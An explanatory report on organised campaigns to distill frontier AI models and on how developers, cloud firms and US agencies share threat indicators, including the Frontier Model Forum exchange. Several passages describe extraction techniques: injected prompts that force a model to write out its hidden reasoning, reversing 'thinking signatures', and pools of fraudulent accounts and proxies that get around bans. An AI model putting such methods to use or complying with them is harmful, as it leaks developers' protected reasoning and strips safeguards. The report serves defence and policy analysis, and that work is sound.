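# Sharing threat information about AI model extraction campaigns between developers and government

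## Why one company sees only part of an extraction campaign

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model (the "teacher"), collects the answers, and trains a second model (the "student") to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The technique also works on a competitor's model if the competitor sells access to it. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described organised attempts to distill their models, some using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Developers, cloud companies and US government agencies now exchange evidence about these attempts because each tends to hold records of only one part.

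Adversarial distillation is distillation from another company's model without permission and against its terms of use. An extraction campaign is a coordinated effort to collect a model's outputs for that purpose through many accounts. A provider is any company that offers access to a model, whether it developed the model, hosts it on a cloud platform or resells access. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term only for extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported extraction attempts by researchers and private companies around the world. The broader definition suits evidence-sharing better, because a provider that notices odd traffic usually doesn't yet know which country it comes from.

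In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, described distillation mainly as a way of making training data. The student model learns by imitating the teacher model's answers to hard problems. The teacher can also filter errors out of a data set, or grade the student's own attempts so that the grades become the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Distillation can't copy a whole model, because that requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

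The most prized material is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Developers generally hide it and show users a summary. OpenAI tested how much the difference matters in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. Student models trained on the exact reasoning did better at coding and security work than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Developers also worry most about safety in security work, because a student can learn the teacher's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws without the safeguards that stop the teacher from helping criminals.

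### Telling a campaign from a busy customer

Honest customers also send enormous numbers of queries, and some of those queries look exactly like a distiller's. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, listed the common extraction methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and added that people also use every one of them for benign reasons. For example, a firm checking its own customer-service bot and a firm training a rival model will both ask a stronger model to grade thousands of replies and explain each grade.

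*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of a prompt that Anthropic had seen in many variations. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. A single request like this would not normally justify a ban. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability and covering subjects a developer would want for training. In the campaign that Anthropic traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the accounts also behaved like a single customer, sending synchronised traffic and sharing payment methods.

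Coordination is probably the strongest of these signs, since an ordinary business has little reason to spread one job over hundreds of accounts under different names. A provider has to compare accounts to detect it, and it can only compare accounts on its own service.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had raised the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and the memo reported new methods designed to get around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google published a report the same day describing one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than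 English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt as it happened, but it did not name a company.

Anthropic disclosed the most. On February 23, it named three Chinese developers and counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
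| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

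MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best-known name, for less than 1 percent.

The last column depends on indicators, which are pieces of evidence that a company can match against its records, such as a network address, a payment detail or a repeated prompt pattern. Attribution is the judgement about which organisation is behind a campaign. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions and gave grounds specific enough to be plausible, but it did not publish the underlying records.

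OpenAI disclosed less in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, which describes an effort to extract what it calls protected reasoning, the hidden record of how a model works through a task. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden text in a form they could read, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, then saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and it said it did not know whether all the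 activity was related.

Those figures average four prompts per user over two days. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, and Moonshot's campaign, which used hundreds of accounts, must have averaged thousands per account. A provider that looked only for unusually heavy accounts might have caught Moonshot's campaign against Claude but would have missed the July campaign against OpenAI.

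In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charges lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Distillation is neutral and widely used, but the charge concerns fraudulent accounts and breach of terms. Whether the charges have factual and legal grounds is hard for outsiders to judge while the companies hold the records.

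### How much the extraction was worth

These numbers don't show how much of any rival model's ability came from extraction. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. CNAS compared this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. It concluded that the extracted data would be larger by orders of magnitude even if the three companies had divided it.

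A third of the total would be roughly eight to twenty times the size of the R1 set, so "orders of magnitude" overstates the difference. The three companies also took unequal shares. If exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set, and MiniMax's came to well over 100 billion. Based on the traffic Anthropic detected, extraction looks important for MiniMax, but the comparison gives little evidence about DeepSeek. Undetected traffic could change these conclusions for any of the three.

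CNAS acknowledges that outsiders cannot properly measure how much extraction helps Chinese developers. That would require training the same Chinese model with and without the extracted data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead looks at the firms' behaviour, arguing that well-funded firms in a highly competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if extraction were not worthwhile. This is good evidence that extraction helps, but it does not show how much. OpenAI's experiment with student models has a similar limit, because it shows that hidden reasoning is valuable to a student model but not how much any competitor obtained. Toner's assessment seems the safest. She told senators that extraction clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but that it is unlikely to be the main reason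 they keep up with American ones.

### Where each company's view ends

Suppose the people running a campaign want the outputs of one OpenAI model. They can query it through OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI can see nearly everything about the requests sent to it directly, including the prompts, account details, network addresses and behaviour over time. It may see little or nothing of the rest, because those requests go to the cloud companies. Amazon promises customers that it does not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Honest businesses choose cloud platforms partly for that promise, so the gap is deliberate.

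Intermediaries divide the evidence further. Routing services, which give software makers a single connection to many companies' models, can use their own credentials with the provider instead of the customer's, and they may send successive requests to different hosts. Unauthorised resellers, who serve people in places where American developers don't offer access, deliberately hide their customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Resellers can't hide the prompts, because the model has to process them to answer, but a prompt cut off from its sender is weak evidence, as the data-analyst example shows.

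Other companies' records can restore some of the missing context. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Anthropic said that industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of its attributions. It did not say which campaigns this applied to, or whether it would have reached the same conclusions alone, so there is only limited public evidence that pooling records works.

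The other reason for sharing is that attackers can continue after a provider bans them. The network behind a banned account opens another. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. If one provider gets good enough at blocking these accounts, the attacker can go elsewhere. OpenAI warned in its February memo that attackers will turn to "the least protected provider". If so, a developer that improves its defences alone mostly moves the campaign to a competitor, and the student model still gets its training data.

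The strength of this argument depends on how interchangeable the teacher models are. The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted what Claude did best, and when Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An attacker that wants a particular model loses something by switching to another developer's model but nothing by switching to another company that hosts the same one, so the argument is strongest between a developer and the cloud platforms and resellers that carry its models.

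OpenAI's September case also supports this. According to OpenAI, the weakness the operators exploited exists in other companies' models too, so a campaign shut out in July could have tried the same method elsewhere. OpenAI said it had passed information about the incident to groups including the Forum, which runs an exchange for its members. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and "relevant authorities".

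Banks, power companies and firms in other industries have long shared threat warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which collect security information from firms in a sector and circulate it among them. AI developers also compete directly with one another, and antitrust law bears on their talks because rivals who share information about customers, or agree on which ones to refuse, may be restricting competition.

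## What is shared, and how matching records reveals a campaign

Rival developers want to exchange a fairly narrow set of information. Just Security mentions technical indicators, the signatures of fraudulent account networks, and changes in attackers' methods. An indicator is only worth sending if the recipient has records to compare it with and a match would be informative. How informative a match is depends on what it proves, how quickly the attacker can replace whatever was matched, and how many honest customers would also match. Most indicators either go stale within days or don't identify a particular person.

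### Accounts, payments and network addresses

Account details include email addresses, names, phone numbers and API keys, the secret strings that let a program use a model. Two providers that find the same email address in their records have very likely found the same operator. By then, the operator may have switched to other accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A list of the banned accounts would have been of little further use to Anthropic, but other providers could still have checked it against their own sign-ups.

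Exact matches on account details rarely flag an unrelated person by chance, but they can flag a victim of the campaign. Anthropic found that the proxy services behind these campaigns often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies, so a second provider that bans the owner of a matching credential may punish the company it was stolen from.

Because operators can change identities easily, US agencies recommend watching how accounts behave. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists warning signs including usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. CyberInsider also lists round-the-clock automated activity, single accounts used from many network addresses, and coordinated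 behaviour across different access routes. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

Most of these signs help a provider search its own records but are less useful to share, since another provider can't look up a usage ratio. The agencies also published the list, so an operator can now increase usage on new accounts slowly to avoid notice. Usage out of proportion to the subscription is harder to hide. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, so an operator who reduces the usage on each subscription has to buy more of them.

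Payment details can link accounts that have nothing else in common, as they did for the accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek. But a shared card proves only that the accounts have the same payer, which may be an honest firm paying for a whole department. Operators can also avoid the match by using virtual cards, which let one holder generate a new number for each account. A provider could then compare the cards' leading digits, which identify the issuer, but the issuer's other customers have them too. Stolen cards pose the same problem as stolen credentials.

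Network addresses are the easiest indicators to exchange and probably the weakest evidence. An address identifies only the last machine that passed on a request, and the Alibaba accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary homes' internet connections. Blocking such an address may block the household. Universities and mobile networks can put thousands of people behind one address, and requests sent through a routing service may show only that service's own servers. Anthropic used network addresses to attribute the campaigns it disclosed in February, but together with request metadata and other evidence.

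### Timing, prompts and methods

Extraction is a production process, and its schedule can reveal it. One sign is many accounts starting and stopping together. Another becomes visible when providers share the times of their bans. The agencies found that operators' software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If provider A tells provider B exactly when it banned a pool of accounts, B can look for accounts whose traffic jumped soon afterwards. Each new ban produces more of this evidence, so it doesn't go stale in the usual way. The evidence is noisy, though, because many honest businesses also use software that switches providers when one stops responding, so an outage at A on the same day would produce the same jump.

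Prompt patterns tend to last longer than accounts. Alibaba's software inserted the same fixed text into every request, which forced Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, then saved that reasoning and converted it into training data. An operator can replace an account without changing the software, but changing the prompt may mean also changing the software that reads the answers. Patterns from an operator's early tests may be especially valuable. Anthropic watched one developer send more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way of extracting Claude's reasoning, and then use the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that had received those few in time could have blocked them before the campaign reached it.

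Prompts can contain a customer's private material, so a provider may prefer to send a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text, although anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess. Two providers can therefore compare hashes without showing each other the prompts. Changing a single comma, however, gives a completely different string. If each request consists of a fixed instruction followed by a new question, the hash of the whole request never repeats, so the provider has to hash the instruction alone. Even then, a paraphrased instruction will not match.

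Comparing prompts by meaning catches paraphrases. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the provider chooses how close two lists must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more rewritten prompts but also more honest customers, probably a great many if the prompt is as ordinary as the data-analyst example from Anthropic's February disclosure.

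Matching prompts reveals little about some campaigns. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their own models and their users into Claude. Real people wrote the questions, so they look genuine, and a provider has to look for whatever the operator adds around them. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations that people had already had with Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic therefore had no extraction prompts to match, but SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor training, and those requests passed through Anthropic's service.

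A description of an extraction method doesn't identify accounts that another provider could search for, but it lets that provider check whether its own model has the weakness the method exploits. For example, Claude returns a "thinking signature" in place of its hidden reasoning, so that later requests can refer back to that reasoning. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. The description exposes no customer's data and stays useful until the provider fixes the weakness. It does little to show who ran a campaign, since DeepSeek used the same method.

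Descriptions are easier to compare when everyone uses the same names. The agencies matched the techniques to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to SecureWorld, they also identified four practices that the catalogue lacked:

- getting around regional and subscription limits with pooled accounts
- routing all requests through one central system
- stripping identifying data automatically
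- choosing among access routes by price

### Thirty-three requests a day

Suppose an operator sends three million requests over 30 days, split evenly among three providers, with 1,000 accounts at each. Each provider receives a million requests, or about 33 per account per day. A person who uses a chatbot throughout the working day could send that many, and a coding agent can send more for a single task.

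The table shows the average number of requests per account per day in real campaigns, calculated from Anthropic's totals. The first row uses figures from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the rest come from Anthropic's September report.

| Activity on Claude | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
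| Moonshot, passing on its customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), cleaning up extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

A few accounts may have been much busier than the average, and the peak shows that Alibaba's operators did not always stay inconspicuous. But a provider that flagged accounts at 100 requests a day would not have flagged the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account.

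A provider that can link 1,000 accounts to one operator sees a single customer sending about 33,000 requests a day, and it doesn't need outside help. Sharing helps when a provider can link only some of the accounts or none of them, or when an operator gives different providers different jobs. For example, Zhipu sent security problems to another American developer's best model to solve and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Someone who saw only the grading could easily have taken it for an ordinary evaluation.

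### One prompt pattern, from alert to ban

In the three-provider example, suppose provider A notices 600 of its 1,000 hostile accounts putting the same instruction in front of different questions. Providers B and C have noticed nothing.

An analyst at A first checks for innocent explanations. Honest customers copy prompts from public guides and software packages, so the analyst searches for the wording online and sets aside any long-standing customers who use it. If the remaining customers all opened their accounts within the same two weeks, the analyst removes everything that belongs to a customer, leaving the instruction, the dates of use and a note on how confident A is.

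Next, A decides how widely recipients may share the warning. Security teams indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
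| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The agencies marked their September advisory TLP:CLEAR. Two days later, WaterISAC (2026) passed it on to water companies under the same label, with a note that the countermeasures were meant for AI developers. Provider A would need a more restrictive label, because the operator would change the prompt as soon as it leaked. Even AMBER is risky, because it allows sharing with clients. A cloud platform's clients include resellers, and a reseller may be carrying the campaign, so AMBER+STRICT is safer. The labels have no legal force of their own, and they cover only who may see the information, so A has to say separately whether B may ban accounts because of it.

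The usual format for the warning is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a software-readable standard for threat information. A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), covers delivery. The sender puts STIX files in a collection on a server, and the recipients' software downloads them over an ordinary secure web connection. Government agencies already publish indicators in STIX. For example, FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) comes with downloadable STIX files.

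A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for, the date from which it is valid and, if the sender wishes, an expiry date, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a TLP label. The expiry date is useful for short-lived evidence such as proxy addresses. The pattern for a single network address looks like this:

`[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.7']`

STIX was designed to describe hacking, so it has standard fields for network addresses, files, email addresses and user accounts, but none for a prompt or a payment card. A STIX indicator can still carry a text-search rule written in another pattern language, which B can run over its stored prompts. This works for fixed wording such as Alibaba's. The sender can also define a new field, but it only helps recipients whose software recognises it.

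Other patterns are hard to express in STIX. It can describe an event that repeats a certain number of times within an hour, but not "the same instruction from 300 different accounts", because its pattern language can't count distinct accounts. It also has no standard way to search for prompts with a similar meaning, because providers may use different software to convert text into numbers, and the results then can't be compared. For patterns like these, A would have to send a written description, and an engineer at B would have to build a detector from it. Existing formats therefore work best for network addresses, which are the weakest evidence of extraction, and work worst for some of the strongest evidence.

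Provider B now searches the prompts it has kept. Some business customers have contracts that require immediate deletion, so B can't search their prompts. Suppose B finds the instruction in 900 accounts, of which 850 are new and resemble the accounts A described, while 50 belong to established customers. Anthropic bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, and can require users to verify their identity when the signals are weaker. It would make sense for B to do the same, banning the 850 if it is confident about them and asking the 50 to verify their identity.

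B should also check with A before banning anyone. If B bans accounts immediately, the operator learns that the instruction exposed the campaign and can change it at C before C has finished searching. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning proxy accounts one by one, so that it can act more effectively against the whole operation.

Finally, B reports back to the sender with a STIX "sighting", a record that it has also found the indicator. B might also discover that its 850 accounts share a dozen payment cards. If A finds the same cards behind the 400 hostile accounts it had missed, which used a different instruction, the companies have found a link that neither could have found alone. Comparing payment details without revealing innocent customers takes special techniques, which a later section covers.

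### How much a match proves

Very few of a provider's customers are running extraction campaigns, so even an accurate test flags mostly honest customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is hostile, and each provider's test flags 90 percent of hostile customers and 1 percent of honest ones. Among ten million customers, 1,000 are hostile, and one provider's test flags 900 of them along with 99,990 honest customers. Only about 0.9 percent of the flagged customers (900 of 100,890) are hostile.

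Suppose that all ten million customers use three providers, and that the providers can recognise the same customer in each other's records. Each flag is 90 times as common among hostile customers as among honest ones, so each additional flag multiplies the odds that a customer is hostile by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to 90 to 9,999 after one flag, 8,100 to 9,999 after two and 729,000 to 9,999 after three. The probability that the customer is hostile is therefore about 0.9% after one flag, 45% after two and 99% after three. The best statistical argument for sharing is that three mediocre tests combined make a very good one.

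The multiplication is valid only if the flags are independent, meaning that an honest customer whom A flags by mistake is no more likely than other honest customers to be flagged by B. A shared proxy breaks this assumption. Suppose that half of each provider's false alarms are honest customers of one proxy service, and that all three providers flag everyone who uses it. Each provider still flags 90 percent of hostile customers and 1 percent of honest ones, but the false alarms now overlap more.

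| Flags | Hostile customers | Honest customers, independent flags | Chance of being hostile | Honest customers, shared proxy | Chance of being hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two providers | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% | about 50,200 | 1.6% |
| Three providers | 729 | about 10 | 99% | about 50,000 | 1.4% |

With the shared proxy, three flags are very weak evidence that a customer is hostile. The third flag even lowers the chance slightly, because the third provider misses some hostile customers but flags all the honest ones using the proxy. If the proxy accounts for only 1 percent of each provider's false alarms, about 1,000 honest customers still get all three flags, and the chance that a customer with three flags is hostile is 42 percent instead of 99.

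Overlap like this is likely, since proxy networks can mix extraction traffic with other customers' requests. Some of the Alibaba accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared proxy can mislead providers about which company is responsible as well as about who is innocent. If providers match customers across their records by the proxy's addresses, they make the problem worse, because they select the customers whose flags are least independent.

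Honest customers can also trigger several alarms without using a proxy. A firm deciding which model to buy may send the same thousands of test questions to all three providers, day and night, and ask each model to grade the others' answers. All three would see high volume, repetition and requests for grading.

The providers can also make their evidence dependent by sharing it. Suppose A warns B, B flags the matching accounts because of the warning, and A then treats those flags as confirmation. A has received its own evidence back, so the odds should not change. To avoid this, B has to tell A whether it found the accounts independently.

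Providers can reduce these errors by combining different kinds of evidence. A shared payment card and a matching prompt are less likely to have the same innocent cause than two matches on network addresses. Providers can also start with a more suspicious group, such as new accounts at a particular reseller. If one in 100 customers in that group is hostile, a customer flagged once has a 48 percent chance of being hostile. How much of this a provider needs to do depends on its actual false-alarm rate, and Anthropic's published descriptions of its detection software don't give one.

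The right standard of proof also depends on what happens to the customer. Asking honest customers to verify their identity is a nuisance, while wrongly banning them can stop their business from working. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers with no way of knowing. If a provider did this after one flag from the test above, more than 99 in 100 of the people affected would be innocent.

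A recipient therefore needs to know why the sender flagged an account. A flag without a reason reveals the least about the customer, but the recipient can't tell whether it is independent of the evidence the recipient already has. That depends on whether the flag came from a card, a prompt or a proxy, and sharing that reveals more about the customer.

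## How the Frontier Model Forum exchange works

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-documented channel for passing such warnings between rival developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mandate included building a secure way for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. In March 2025, almost a year before the disclosures of 2026, the members signed a sharing agreement written mainly for weapons, hacking and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They later began sharing information about extraction campaigns, which fit the agreement imperfectly.

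### The agreement of March 2025

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on March 28, 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with the members' technical experts and lawyers what the firms could tell one another and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The agreement is meant to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

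The Forum started cautiously, trying the idea on material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an interpretation of where evidence from an extraction campaign would go.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Evidence from an extraction campaign |
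| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, tampering with training data | The method Moonshot used to turn Claude's "thinking signatures" back into its full reasoning |
| Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators | Email addresses, payment details, prompt patterns, the company suspected |
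| Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons, offensive hacking, models acting autonomously | Little directly, unless a member finds that a distilled model has kept a dangerous ability without its safeguards |

Most evidence of an extraction campaign belongs in the threats category, because opening accounts with false details is a form of unauthorised access. It is harder to show that sharing the evidence serves the agreement's purpose, because a competitor that copies a model's coding ability mainly harms the developer's business, which the agreement isn't meant to protect.

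The Forum's February 2026 brief on distillation warned that a distilled model can keep its teacher's coding skill but little of its safety training. This safety argument is strong for a campaign like Zhipu's, which sent security problems to an American model to solve, but much weaker for DeepSeek's attempt to collect inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. The Forum's public descriptions don't quote the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of campaign it covers.

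### What a recipient may do with a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Members may use it to improve threat detection, monitoring, safeguards and incident response plans. They may also use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, run safety evaluations, do safety research, write internal safety guidance, and train their models to close known safety gaps.

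Such a limit matters more for extraction than for most security threats, because a useful warning can also teach its recipient how to extract a model. If Anthropic sent a competitor the few methods it had seen extract Claude's reasoning, the competitor could use them on Claude. The list of uses forbids that, as it forbids passing the names of large customers to a sales team. The Forum doesn't explain how it would discover a breach, so compliance probably depends on members' lawyers and the fear of losing access.

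In the earlier example, provider A found a suspicious instruction and sent it to provider B. Under the Forum's list of nine uses, B could add the instruction to its monitoring system, search its own accounts and decide by itself whether to ban any. All nine concern what a company does with its own models and systems, and none covers a joint decision about which customers to refuse.

The brief also separates information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it.

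| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Continuous, usually before any particular incident | After an incident, within a set period | While the incident is going on |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
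| Example from an extraction campaign | A sends B the suspicious instruction | A notifies an agency that a campaign has passed a legal threshold | A bans the accounts and fixes the weakness |

The Forum separates them because a system that mixes them may serve none of them well, covering too much to be useful or too little for real oversight. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, and argues that voluntary sharing suits early, uncertain signs that fall below a reporting threshold. Extraction campaigns produce many such signs. For example, an instruction repeated across 600 accounts may come from a distiller or from a popular software package, and a company would be foolish to raise it with a rival if doing so could start an official process.

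Extraction campaigns can move quickly. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the July campaign within four days of the surge, so a warning that spent a week in legal review would have arrived after the busiest days. The agreement covers sharing, but the Forum has not described any promise by members to act on a warning or to send one within a certain time.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026 is the main public record of the exchange's first year. Members reported sharing security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from an honest researcher or someone planning harm. In May, the Forum said shared information had led to "concrete safety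 and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* repeats the three categories but gives no figures for the exchange. It reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when 61 percent of spending went on programmes. Those programmes also include work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and safety frameworks, so the exchange probably runs on well under $2 million a year, not counting the time of the members' own staff. That could easily pay for a secure system and a few people to maintain it, but not for a team of analysts comparing the records of six very large companies.

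None of these publications gives the number of warnings, the share that came from each member, the time a warning takes to arrive, the number of accounts that members banned as a result, or the number of honest customers flagged by mistake. Keeping the content of warnings secret is sensible, because operators would change any prompt or payment method they saw on a public list. But operators would learn almost nothing from summary figures such as the average delay, which would show outsiders whether warnings arrive in hours or months. Without such figures, the only evidence on results is that the Forum, which runs the exchange, described its first year as "promising".

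Toner told senators that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that helps governments and the public understand AI risks. The Forum designed its system partly to protect members' intellectual property, which is a reasonable reason to keep the warnings themselves confidential but a poor reason to withhold totals.

### How the exchange turned to distillation

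The February progress update didn't mention distillation, although OpenAI's memo and Google's report had appeared four days earlier. The Forum published its brief on distillation a week after the update, on the day Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The brief described extraction methods and the abilities that distillers look for, but it didn't describe any exchange of evidence between members.

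Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gave the first public account of the exchange on April 6. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

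Some later accounts made the exchange sound more formal than it was. Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the companies had announced a plan to detect Chinese extraction and report on it publicly. Bloomberg had described a private effort already under way, which only one participant would discuss. FDD called the effort a strong first step, but said the companies would need more explicit government oversight before they could share more.

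The members didn't need a new agreement for this because the one they had signed already covered threat indicators. The safety argument in the February brief may have helped their lawyers accept distillation as a subject, but nobody involved has described how that decision was made.

### Meserole's testimony

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave a fuller account to the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on June 4, 2026. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole testified to inform the debate without endorsing particular measures.

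In the written version of *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that distillation worsens AI's other security risks in two ways. First, it helps foreign rivals build models faster, and state-linked hackers can then use those models against the United States. Second, when a developer releases a distilled model openly, anyone can use its abilities without safeguards. Meserole concluded that efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation.

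On information sharing, the written testimony made these requests:

- Congress and the agencies should strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones.
- The government should make clear what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, with guidance on distillation being "especially valuable".
- Agencies should explain when they might have to disclose sensitive information that companies give them voluntarily.
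- Channels should carry fewer, more useful warnings.

The first request is an argument against the center for AI security information that the US government proposed in July 2025. Meserole plausibly argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting a new institution. But Meserole runs the Forum, one of the channels that would benefit, and its small membership weakens the case.

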